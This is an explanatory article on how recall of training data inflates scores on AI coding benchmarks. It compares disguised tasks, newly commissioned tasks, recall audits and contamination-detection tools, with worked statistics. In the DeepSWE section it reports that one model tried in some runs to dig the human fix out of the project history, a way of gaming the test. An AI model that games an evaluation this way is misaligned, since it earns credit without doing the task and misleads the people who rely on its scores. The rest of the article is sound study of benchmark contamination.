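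The tests may be one reason. They covered 58.7% of the branches (the alternative paths through the code) in the real classes, compared with 93.2% in the hand-written ones. The team also acknowledges that automatically generated tests may check only that code runs, not that its results are right. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), a later benchmark of whole classes, is stricter and includes a task only if the tests run more than 90% of the statements in the reference solution.

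A more basic problem is that nobody knows whether the models were trained on the "seen" classes. CodeSearchNet contains single functions paired with their comments, so a model trained on it would have been exposed to the methods separately, never to the whole class. Rahman and colleagues therefore call the comparison "suggestive rather than a definitive test of memorization" in the November 2026 revision of their paper. The "unseen" label is also uncertain. Three of the models were released in August 2025, so SWE-rebench's release-date rule would probably flag some of the newer classes as possibly contaminated.

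The two groups may also differ in difficulty. Their classes averaged 74 and 188 lines. The team reports that this difference is not significant, perhaps because a few very long classes raised one mean, but that doesn't show the groups are equally hard. The newer projects also had only a few months to collect their 10 stars and 50 commits, while the older ones had years. If the newer classes were easier for models, perhaps because AI tools helped write some of them, this could hide an advantage that models gained from exposure to the older ones.

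Even a conclusive result for these classes might not carry over to SWE-bench. A project with 10 stars may appear only once or twice in a training set, while Django's code appears in many copies, along with tutorials and discussions of its bugs. Models tend to memorize code that is repeated often in their training data. RealClassEval could therefore be right that exposure to obscure projects raises scores little, even if scores on the best-known benchmarks are inflated.

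The large drop from exercises to real code is easier to trust than the absence of a gap, but it has more than one possible cause. ClassEval has been public since 2023, and the seven models' stated cutoffs are all June 2024 or later, so recall may have raised the scores on the exercises. Missing context also matters, since a programmer working on the Django add-on can open another file and find `get_domain()`, but the models could not. Rahman and colleagues accept that part of the drop probably comes from withholding the rest of the project, and that tools with access to it may do better. Length and complexity seem to matter less, since the size and structure of the models' code explained only a small part of the drop.

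### Asking for more on the same tasks

Researchers can test the effect of realism without changing the code, by grading the same solutions against stricter requirements. The model's exposure to the code stays constant, so any fall in the score comes from the stricter requirements. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, provides such a comparison. It has 284 tasks based on 18 open-source projects: 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 requests to write tests and 70 refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does.

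A refactoring must pass the project's tests and meet a checklist written by experienced engineers. The checklist includes, for example, whether the model removed the duplicated code and deleted functions that are no longer used. Another language model marks each item yes or no.

Eight models, all run in the same simple scaffold, each passed the tests on 60–80% of the refactorings. When they also had to meet the checklist, they passed between 10% and 39%. One task in k6, a tool for load-testing websites, was to replace two methods with a single new one and delete the old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6, run in Anthropic's own scaffold, added the new method but left the old ones in place. It also failed a hidden test because the new method reran the same code when it should have returned a saved result.

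This is better evidence for realism than the drop from ClassEval to RealClassEval, since the tasks and the models' solutions are identical under both standards. The higher figure would badly mislead a reader who wants to know whether a model can maintain a codebase, even if no answer had leaked. But the comparison cannot show that exposure is unimportant, because recall might have raised both scores, and the two percentages don't show by how much. Raghavendra and colleagues looked for signs of recall separately.

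### Correct solutions that differ from the human ones

The refactoring tasks come from real merged pull requests, so the gold patches are public even though the instructions are new. The projects have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share them on the same terms. Raghavendra and colleagues think the licences make model developers less likely to train on the code, but don't rule it out.

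They therefore compared the models' passing solutions with the gold patches. Their first measure, Jaccard similarity, takes the set A of lines that the model added and the set G of lines that the gold patch added, and divides the number they share by the number of different lines in both together:

J = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. The second measure compares the raw text of the two patches in order, so it gives partial credit for similar stretches. A model that recited gold patches would produce many scores close to 1. These are the averages:

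| Task and model | Jaccard similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Refactoring, GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Test writing, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Test writing, GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

All four rows are for models run in their developers' own scaffolds. The test-writing figures were about the same or slightly lower in the simpler scaffold.

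The test-writing scores are low, since there are many ways to write a good set of tests and the models mostly wrote theirs differently. The refactoring scores are less reassuring than they look, because Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared lines by the number of distinct lines in both patches combined. If two patches are equally long, a score of 0.51 means they share about two-thirds of their lines, and 0.35 means they share about half.

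Such overlap doesn't have to come from memory. A refactoring often moves existing code from one file to another, so two programmers working independently would add many of the same lines. In 64% of these tasks, the instructions also specify the new code's interface, meaning how other code will call it. A score of 0.51 could be normal or a sign of recall. To tell which, one would need to know how closely the gold patch resembles solutions by people or models that have certainly never seen it.

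Raghavendra and colleagues judged the spread of scores inconsistent with word-for-word recitation, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out memorisation. Both measures could easily miss partial recall. A model might recall which files the original programmer changed, or that one unusual case needs special treatment, and then write every line itself. The text would look new even though the hardest decision came from memory. GPT-5.2's recall of Django's `edit_only` parameter is an example.

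Jaccard similarity is also easy to lower by accident, because it counts two lines as the same only if they match exactly, apart from spaces at the ends. If a model reproduces a memorized ten-line patch but renames a variable that appears on every line, the score is 0. The text measure would still detect most of the resemblance, which is a good reason to use both, but it also compares wording rather than ideas.

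The similarity check therefore makes it unlikely that the models succeeded on SWE Atlas by wholesale copying. But it doesn't measure how many of their successes depended on having seen the projects before. To measure that, testers would have to vary how familiar a task is while keeping its difficulty the same.

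## The third view: make tasks new instead of relying on dates or secrecy

Some researchers alter known tasks so that models no longer recognise them, while others commission tasks that nobody has set before. Both groups aim to make the tasks themselves new, so that they do not have to rely on a task's date or keep it secret.

They have practical reasons. SWE-rebench shows that fresh tasks are scarce and age quickly. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen and colleagues add that newer collections cover fewer kinds of bugs because they leave out many of the rare problems found in large, old projects.

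Fresh tasks also differ from old ones in more than whether the model has seen them, so a lower score on them is hard to interpret. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for altering existing tasks instead of building new ones. A tester can compare an altered task with its original, which has the same bug and hidden tests.

### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a project

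Chen and colleagues' tool, SchrodingerRepo, changes how the issue and the code look in tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The changes come at four levels, which testers can apply separately or together.

Level 1 rewrites the issue. One language model paraphrases the text, reorders the information and drops details that don't affect the task. Another compares the result with the original and restores any missing requirements, and an engineer then reviews it.

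Level 2 renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. The tool collects these names from the code, except those that belong to Python or outside libraries, and splits them into words. It then replaces each word with the same substitute throughout the project. In Django, `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, so the class `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. The files on disk keep their real names. A translation program changes the names in everything the model reads, including the issue, and changes them back in the model's commands before running them.

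Level 3 changes the order of functions, classes and methods within a file. Python reads a file from top to bottom, so some definitions have to come before others that use them. The tool maps these dependencies and picks a random order that satisfies them.

Level 4 rewrites the code around the bug to do the same thing in a different way, but keeps the bug. To save computing time, the team applied levels 3 and 4 only to the files and passages that the gold patch affects.

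For these two levels, the team ran each project's tests on the altered code to check that the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. If a fail-to-pass test had passed, the rewrite might have fixed the bug by accident. Reviewers also compared 100 random tasks at each level with the originals and judged them equivalent. A rewrite could still change behaviour that no test covers, but this is unlikely to affect many scores.

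The new names and order depend on a random seed, so testers can generate a different version for every run. Chen and colleagues used three versions of each task and averaged the results. If testers altered the tasks only once and published them, developers could train on the altered versions too.

### Lower scores and longer searches

Chen and colleagues ran four models in mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, followed by the change in percentage points for each level alone.

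| Model | Original | All four levels | Issue reworded | Names changed | Order changed | Code rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 0.0 | −7.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 0.0 | −6.4 | −3.4 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −2.0 | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | – | – | – | – |

With all four levels, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's fell the most, but its result is not comparable with the others because it was tested only on the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of leakage in a separate recall experiment. Scores for the three models tested on all 500 tasks fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

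Renaming accounted for most of the drop in scores. For DeepSeek, renaming alone lowered the score as much as all four levels combined. Rewording the issue did not change either GPT model's score, so if these models were drawing on memory, their recall did not depend on the issue's original wording.

The models also took more actions per task, with the average rising from 20 to 33 for GPT-5.1 and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini each used more than 80% of their extra actions to find and explore code, and the rest to edit and test.

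In one Django task, for example, the issue involves a method called `get_FOO_display()`, which Django creates for certain fields, with the field's name in place of `FOO`. According to the issue, this overwrites a method of the same name that the programmer has written. In the original project, the model searched for that name pattern and soon found the file that creates the method. The fix was to check whether the method already exists before creating it.

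In the disguised project, the pattern had become `render_FOO_label()`, and the folder `django/db/models/fields` had become `storage_engine/object_models/entries`. The model listed directories, searched the source and test files, and built a small example to confirm what the code did. It took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same patch. This nearly sixfold increase is an extreme case, since even DeepSeek's average only about doubled.

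The disguise is limited because, as the identical patch shows, it does not change the underlying bug. A model that has memorized the Django maintainers' fix can still use it once it has found the right place in the code.

### A control on newer tasks

The fall in a model's score can have two parts. Let M be the points it loses because it can no longer use its memory, and D the points it loses because the altered task is harder even for someone who has never seen the original:

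fall = M + D

M should be zero on tasks that a model cannot have seen, so any fall in its score measures D alone. Chen and colleagues therefore disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model's resolve rate was 17.27% on both the original and disguised versions. They conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder to solve. If they are right, D is zero and memory accounts for all 11.2 points that this model lost on SWE-bench Verified.

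But 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. A model that attempts unchanged tasks a second time will usually solve a few that it failed before and fail a few that it solved. Suppose GPT-5.4-mini typically gains five tasks and loses five this way. Chance could then move the total by up to about six tasks in either direction, at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(5 + 5) ≈ 6.2). Six tasks are more than five percentage points, so on this assumption D could be about half of the 11.2-point fall without showing up in the control.

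Percentage points may also be the wrong scale, since a score of 17% has less room to fall than a score of 47%. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about 24% fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop from 19 solved tasks would be only four or five tasks, which chance could also hide. The control therefore fits Chen and colleagues' explanation, but it cannot rule out that the disguise made the old tasks harder.

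The number of actions is more informative because all 110 tasks contribute to it. It rose by 8% on the newer tasks and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that renaming hinders the model much more when the original names are familiar. But the two sets of tasks come from different projects. Chen and colleagues saw larger increases in widely used, long-standing projects. These are probably the most familiar to models, but they may also contain more code to search.

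A larger control, preferably with several models, would help. If tasks changed between success and failure at the rate assumed above, reducing the margin of error to two points would take about 870 new tasks, but a shortage of new tasks was one of the reasons for disguising old ones.

### Names carry meaning as well as memories

D is probably above zero. A programmer can guess from the name `QuerySet` that the class has something to do with a set of database queries, while `LedgerSuite` sounds like accounting software. So even someone who had never heard of Django would probably find the disguised version harder to navigate.

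In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested how much models from 2024 and 2025 depend on the names in code. They replaced the names in ClassEval's hand-written classes and asked the models to describe each class. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Its average score for describing classes, which GPT-4o also graded, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 for describing solutions to LiveCodeBench's contest problems, where a typical variable name is about two letters long.

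Le and colleagues also asked models to work out what a program returns, which should not depend on names. Scores usually fell here too, and the team suspects that the original names had helped the models recall answers. They have some direct evidence for this. When they changed the inputs to the LiveCodeBench programs, Llama 4 Maverick gave the answer for the old input nine times with the original names, five times with confusing names and three times with misleading ones.

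Memory cannot explain all the drops in score, though, because their size depended on the new names. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.0% on ClassEval with the original names, 89.8% with terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and 69.3% with strings of look-alike characters. Both replacements removed the original names, so they should have disrupted memory equally. The test used only 37 classes, but a gap of 20 points is hard to attribute to chance. The model probably had trouble telling the look-alike names apart.

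In RepoMirage, Li and colleagues made tasks harder without changing what the code does. They routed imports (the lines that bring in code from elsewhere) through a chain of four extra steps and moved constants into separate data files. They also renamed the file that needed fixing and placed similar-looking decoys nearby. On SWE-bench Verified, the average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from about 5 to 13.

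As with SchrodingerRepo, scores fell and models searched more, but the two teams explain their results differently. Li and colleagues conclude that models are poor at connecting information across files, while Chen and colleagues conclude that models had been relying on familiar names and layouts. Each explanation could be partly right for both experiments, since RepoMirage also hides file paths that a model may remember, and SchrodingerRepo also removes names that help a reader new to the code. A fall in the pass rate is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

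The code a model writes can reveal more than its pass rate. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an experiment that renames 5, 10 or 19 symbols in a library and then checks which names the model uses. If it writes only the original name, it has fallen back on what it learned in training. If it writes a name from neither version, it has made one up. Both mistakes can stop the program from running, so a pass rate would not distinguish them.

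A score that stays level after the code is changed doesn't rule out recall either. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) applied behaviour-preserving changes to 226 test cases and warns that the results are not strong evidence against memorisation, partly because a model may recognise familiar code in a new form. Score drops on SchrodingerRepo may overstate the effect of exposure because the new names remove useful meaning, or understate it because a model can still remember the repair.

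### Changing the answer as well

*RustMizan* (2026) applies similar disguises to Rust programs with security flaws. It renames variables and functions, changes the formatting and turns one kind of loop into another, and it rejects any version that does not compile. It also cites results from two earlier tools. CodeMorph lowered accuracy on code completion by 25% on average, and Defects4J-Trans reduced the number of correct patches by up to 49%.

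Security tasks are especially hard to alter, because a small rewrite can remove the flaw that the model is meant to find or introduce a new one. Compiling the program would not reveal either change. SchrodingerRepo uses a stronger check, which is that the bug still makes the right tests fail, but this depends on having such tests.

All of these disguises leave the correct answer unchanged, so remembering it still helps. *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), which tests whether models can turn clinical rules into working code, avoids this problem in one check. The check keeps the name of a well-known clinical instrument (a standard questionnaire or score) but changes its rules, so a model that writes the familiar rules from memory will get the task wrong.

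Changing a task's rules makes a failure easier to interpret, especially if the code follows the old rules exactly. This works well for tasks whose requirements fit in a short specification. But doing the same with a Django bug would mean changing what Django is supposed to do, then rewriting the tests and the gold patch to match, which is more or less writing a new task.

### DeepSWE's original tasks

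DeepSWE consists entirely of new tasks. It comes from Datacurve, a company that produces training data for AI developers. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), an engineer at the company, describes 113 tasks for 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. The task writers competed for bounties on Datacurve's platform. Many are maintainers or core contributors of the projects, so they could judge what a useful change would look like and whether the project would accept it.

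The authors never submitted their changes to the projects, according to Epoch AI, so developers had no public pull request to collect. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a newsletter article, says the tasks come from private codebases, but the projects are public, so models may know them well.

The tasks also require much more code than those in SWE-bench. The reference solutions average 668 lines, about 20 times as long as the average gold patch in the original SWE-bench, and models typically change seven files. The instructions average only 2,158 characters. They are deliberately short because a detailed list of functions would leave the model less to plan.

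The hidden tests check what the program does and don't require it to be organised like the author's own solution. In Shi's example, the model must support two ways of calling a hook, which is user code that a program runs at a set point. One way finishes immediately and the other has to wait for a result. A suitable test calls the hook both ways and accepts any code that handles them correctly. In roughly two-thirds of the Claude runs that his team examined, the model left out part of a multi-part request, for example by implementing only the first way.

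Every model runs in mini-swe-agent without internet access and attempts each task four times. Version 1.1 also deletes all project history except the starting point. Shi says that in trials that included SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the human fix from the history in 25% of runs, while the GPT models never did. A commissioned task should have no human fix in the history to recover, unless the project later makes the same change.

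The scores were already high by September 2026. The table combines DeepSWE results from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) with October results from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which presents another commissioned benchmark. A dash means the October results do not include that model.

| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 73.0% | 23.9% |
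| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | – |

OpenAI reported the same DeepSWE figure for GPT-6 Astra, according to InfoQ (2026). With 113 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about four points, so the order of these six models is uncertain. In his talk, which used results from July, Shi presented clear gaps between models as an advantage of DeepSWE over SWE-bench Pro, but the gaps among the leaders are now small.

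High scores on original tasks are evidence against the idea that models rely mainly on remembered solutions. They do not show how much memory adds to scores on SWE-bench Verified, because DeepSWE's tasks differ from that benchmark's in size, language and type. Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE includes too little refactoring and bug localization.

Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells data for training models to code, and Shi describes DeepSWE as part of its effort to show that this data works. A benchmark that exposes models' weaknesses can help Datacurve sell that data. The company also helps some AI developers track their models' performance on DeepSWE. Outsiders therefore have a reason to check the scores, and they can partly do so using Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* database. It holds 36,289 individual results, so researchers can see each model's average score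 and which tasks it solves.

### What new tasks cost, and how long they last

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode 2.0 partly from existing work. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, adapting changes from projects they maintain. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. Copying the accepted change is therefore less useful, but a model that remembers it may still know what the task is about and how to do most of it.

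FrontierCode's grading is stricter than DeepSWE's. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets no points, and any other solution gets a weighted total over a checklist, so the two columns in the table are not on the same scale. Still, the gaps between models are much wider on FrontierCode, where GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi K3 by 25 points, than on DeepSWE, where it leads by less than six. Cognition does not seem to have made the new version favour its own model, SWE-2, which ranked third of eight models on the previous version and sixth on this one.

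At 40 hours each, 100 tasks would take one expert 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Datacurve has published DeepSWE's tasks and reference solutions. This lets other researchers inspect them, but it also lets developers train on them, as happened with HumanEval's hand-written problems. To keep such a benchmark new, its owner has to withhold the tasks or keep paying for more.

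## How much of a public benchmark score comes from recall?

New tasks help with future benchmarks, but how far to trust existing scores on old ones depends on whether models remember the tasks and whether remembering lets them solve tasks they would otherwise fail. There is plenty of evidence that models remember old tasks, and people often cite it as if it also showed how much scores are inflated.

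A model can train on a fix and still fail the task. The gold patch for one Django bug, which concerns time zone names, changes a single line in `_get_timezone_name`. That line was probably in the training data of Doubao-Seed, the model behind the top entry on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in October 2025, but the model edited a different function, `_prepare_tzname_delta`, and failed. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all ten leading entries had failed even though the fixes had probably been in the training data. In 16 of them, the models had changed the wrong part of the code. A model may also have memorized a fix that it could have worked out without having seen it.

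### What models can recite

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, issue text, gold patch and hidden tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its questions and instructions or write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 might have given answers away, a second judge checked the strong cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

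There is one published example for each model. Gemini received only the ID of the Django username task, whose fix replaces `$` with `\Z`. It wrote a close version of the issue and the complete patch, with the correct line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a sentence from another Django issue, about a needless database query when a username is missing. It named the right class and method and wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds, which stop the login if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early, before the step that looks for the username under another field name. An application that passes an email address instead of a username would then reject every login.

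When asked about a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The gold patch for this task only deletes code, and the quoted lines are the ones it deletes. Those lines were in Astropy before the fix, and the question described what the fix was meant to stop, so a model that knew the old file well could have answered without seeing the patch.

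The examples leave little doubt that Gemini and GPT-5.2 had trained on some of the answers. But OpenAI did not publish how many strong cases it found, so its audit doesn't show how common such recall is. When OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, gave the three published tasks and six others to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model attempted each task five times in separate sessions. Song assumes that a remembered answer comes out the same every time, while reasoning produces some variety even at the most predictable setting.

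On each Django task, all five patches were identical, character for character. The model produced them within six seconds, without any analysis, and they fitted files it had not been shown. On the Astropy task, Opus 4.6 analysed the problem each time and its patches varied, so it seems to have solved the task afresh, although its predecessor could quote the task's details. Song suggests that models recall a solution either completely or not at all, but nine tasks are too few to establish that. Both Django fixes are only a line or two long, so there are few ways for patches to differ.

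### Memory or a good guess?

Most evidence of recall is less clear than a recited patch, because issues contain many clues to the answer. In the SWE-Bench Illusion study, Liang et al. (2025) asked models to name the file that needed fixing without showing them the project's structure. According to Song, the models were right up to 76% of the time on the benchmark's tasks and up to 53% on files from elsewhere.

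The 53% baseline suggests that a model can often work out the file from the issue. The other 23 points could come from remembering the tasks. They could also come from knowing how Django or SymPy arranges its files, which isn't contamination, or from issues that mention the file more often.

Chen and colleagues, who built the SchrodingerRepo disguises, first tested what models remembered by giving them hints in stages. Human experts split each SWE-bench Verified issue into hints ranging from vague to specific. The model started with the task's ID and a few vague hints, and could not see the code. After each round, the experts compared its answer with the real fix and looked for correct details that were not in any hint. They then revealed another hint or asked the model to be more concrete.

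Each model showed evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it gave details of the patch or the tests. But the 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, and Liang et al.'s baseline suggests that models can often do this for issues they have never seen. The experts would have to repeat the exercise on tasks written after the models' release to find out how much was guesswork. Guessing less plausibly explains the 18%, though a good programmer might well guess a fix as short as `\Z`.

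A similar problem affects tests that ask a model to continue a piece of code. In *DEVOPS-GYM*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used such a test to choose projects for a benchmark in Java and Go. They took 20 snippets from each project's configuration, build and test files, showed a model 50 tokens from each snippet and asked for the next 50. They counted a snippet as memorised if the continuation met any of five criteria for similarity to the original, such as a run of more than 30 matching tokens.

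For the Java library fastjson2, the test flagged 73% of snippets with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with GPT-4o. But it also flagged 10% of snippets with both models for JUnit, one of the cleanest projects screened. The team attributes the JUnit flags to standard patterns and settings that look alike everywhere, so it accepted projects with rates below 20%. JUnit is a very widely used testing tool, however, so some of its 10% may be real memory, which the test can't distinguish from standard patterns.

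Access to a model's internal workings helps less than one might expect in identifying its training data. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect which code files a model had trained on. Entrants had full access to the models, but the organisers had removed files that a program could classify by vocabulary alone.

The organisers scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training file above a random file from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5. On one model, the winning method scored 0.77 and the others between 0.56 and 0.60. Bug fixes can be even harder to detect than whole files. In one Astropy task, the entire fix replaces `1` with `right`, which barely changes the probabilities that a model assigns to the code.

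### BenchChecker looks for the fix in the project's history

Wu and colleagues avoid this difficulty with BenchChecker, a two-stage tool that checks whether a fix was available to train on, rather than whether the model remembers it.

The first stage checks whether the project was in the training data. BenchChecker finds code that recurs within the project and cuts it off just before a rare word that the preceding text doesn't give away. It then asks the model to continue, and counts a hit if the model produces the word. If the model hits k times in n queries, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is

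p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

where P₀ is the hit rate on projects that the model has not seen, about 0.08 for Python in the team's trials. With 50 queries, one would expect four hits by chance, and the probability of ten or more is about 0.6%. The actual tool also gives more weight to hits on rarer words. Every commercial model that the team checked passed the 5% threshold on all the projects in SWE-bench Verified, as one would expect with such popular projects.

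In the second stage, which doesn't use the model, BenchChecker takes the project as it stood at the model's training cutoff and looks for the fix in the function that the gold patch changed. If the code has changed so much that a comparison is inconclusive, the tool puts the later code in place of the gold patch and runs the task's tests. A task counts as seen if the fix is still there and as clean otherwise. In trials on open models with known training data, the method caught about 98% of the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the clean ones.

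A model's score S on the whole benchmark is then a weighted average of its scores on the seen and clean tasks:

S = c · p_seen + (1 − c) · p_unseen

Here c is the share of tasks that the model has seen. The top entry, which used Doubao-Seed, resolved 394 of the 500 tasks, or 78.8%. BenchChecker judged 174 tasks clean, so c is 326/500, or 65.2%. The entry resolved 130 of the clean tasks (74.7%) and 264 of the others (81.0%):

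0.652 × 81.0% + 0.348 × 74.7% = 78.8%

If the model would also have resolved 74.7% of the seen tasks without having seen them, exposure added 4.1 points to its overall score. But the samples are small, so this estimate is uncertain. The 6.3-point gap between the two groups has a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 14, so exposure could have added anywhere from zero to nine points.

Wu and colleagues report the drop as a share of the original score. It was 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, released in 2025, and they conclude that newer models generalise better. But Doubao-Seed had the smallest drop of the 2025 models, and the others lost between 8.7% and 14.7%. The drops were larger on Multi-SWE-bench, a set of 128 harder Java tasks. Llama 4 lost more than half its score there, though it had originally resolved only 20 tasks, four of them clean.

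### The clean tasks are harder

The weighted average is correct however one divides the tasks, but the gap between the groups measures the effect of exposure only if the groups are equally hard, which they are not here. Most of the benchmark's fixes predate 2023, and nearly all the models apart from GPT-4 have cutoffs in 2024 or later. For these models, the clean tasks are mostly old fixes that someone later removed or rewrote. A task counts as seen only if every part of its patch survives, so tasks with large patches, which tend to be difficult, are more likely to end up in the clean group.

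The benchmark's difficulty ratings confirm the imbalance. Reviewers estimated that 42 of the 500 tasks would take a programmer between one and four hours. These tasks make up 14% of the clean tasks for Doubao-Seed and 5% of the seen ones.

It is possible to correct for this by giving each difficulty level the same weight among the clean tasks as it has in the full benchmark. Doubao-Seed resolved 48 of the 57 clean tasks rated under 15 minutes, 73 of 91 rated at 15 minutes to an hour, 9 of 25 rated at one to four hours, and failed the only one rated longer. The full benchmark has 194, 261, 42 and 3 tasks at these levels, so the corrected score is

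(194 × 48/57 + 261 × 73/91 + 42 × 9/25 + 3 × 0/1) / 500 = 77.6%

The table shows the same correction for other models, based on each model's best leaderboard entry. These entries were produced with different scaffolds, and the models from before 2025 are only of historical interest.

| Model and release date | All tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, corrected for difficulty | Drop before and after correction (points) |
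|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% | 9.5 → 7.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 36.0% | 13.9 → 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 42.0% | 26.4% | 28.6% | 15.6 → 13.4 |
| Claude 3.7 (February 2025) | 63.2% | 53.9% | 56.8% | 9.3 → 6.4 |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 → 2.9 |
| Doubao-Seed (May 2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% | 4.1 → 1.2 |
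| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 7.4 → 4.1 |

The correction removes about 70% of Doubao-Seed's drop but less than a quarter of GPT-4's. The four difficulty levels are broad, so the clean tasks may also be harder within each level, and the true effect of exposure could be even smaller. The decline over time is also less steady in percentage points than in relative terms. GPT-4 lost fewer points than the two models from 2024 because it started from a lower score.

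All ten leading entries lost more than 20% of their score on tasks rated at one to four hours, but mostly less than 10% on shorter tasks. Wu and colleagues infer that models rely more on memory when a bug is hard. This is plausible, because recall can only help on tasks a model would otherwise fail, and more of the hard tasks are like that. But for most of these entries, the comparison uses the same 25 clean tasks and 17 seen ones. If those 25 happen to be unusually hard, every entry will show a drop, so the agreement between the ten adds little support for the inference.

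BenchChecker can also miss exposure, because a model may have seen the fix for a "clean" task in an old copy of the project, a pull request or a discussion of the bug. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BenchChecker doesn't detect these routes. For models trained on full project histories, they recommend discarding every task from any project that passes the first stage, which would leave no tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If a model remembers some of the supposedly clean fixes, the gap between the groups understates the effect of exposure.

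Other methods give estimates of a similar size. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible, including the one that required the unmentioned `edit_only` parameter. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, recall on these tasks would account for 6.2 points of its score. This estimate requires no comparison group, but it leaves out ordinary tasks on which memory may have helped, and a few of the 31 could be lucky guesses. The three models that Chen and colleagues tested on the full benchmark lost 6 to 11 points when the projects were disguised, though some of that loss may have occurred because the disguise made the tasks harder.

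### How developers screen their own scores

Developers can compare a model's patches with the gold patches and rescore the model without the tasks where it appears to have recalled the solution. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes such a screen for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version in several programming languages.

A Claude model compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the patch came from memory. It gives weight to distinctive comments and to exact matches in code where other solutions would have worked. Anthropic tells it to ignore overlap that any competent programmer would produce. A second, simpler check looks for copied comments. If either check flags an attempt by any model in the comparison, Anthropic treats the task as possibly memorised for all of them.

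Anthropic repeated the scoring at every possible threshold because no single one is obviously right. At a probability threshold of 0.7, the screen removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On the full benchmarks, the lead was 13.1 points on Verified (93.9% against 80.8%), 9.5 on Multilingual and 24.4 on Pro. Anthropic concludes that memory does not explain the improvement, and adds that Mythos Preview made similar gains on internal tests that do not appear in any training data.

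This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is the better programmer, but weaker evidence of how much recall adds to either model's score. Excluding the flagged tasks raised the older models' pass rates and left Mythos Preview's roughly unchanged, so the flagged tasks were harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some difficult tasks that the older models could not solve by themselves.

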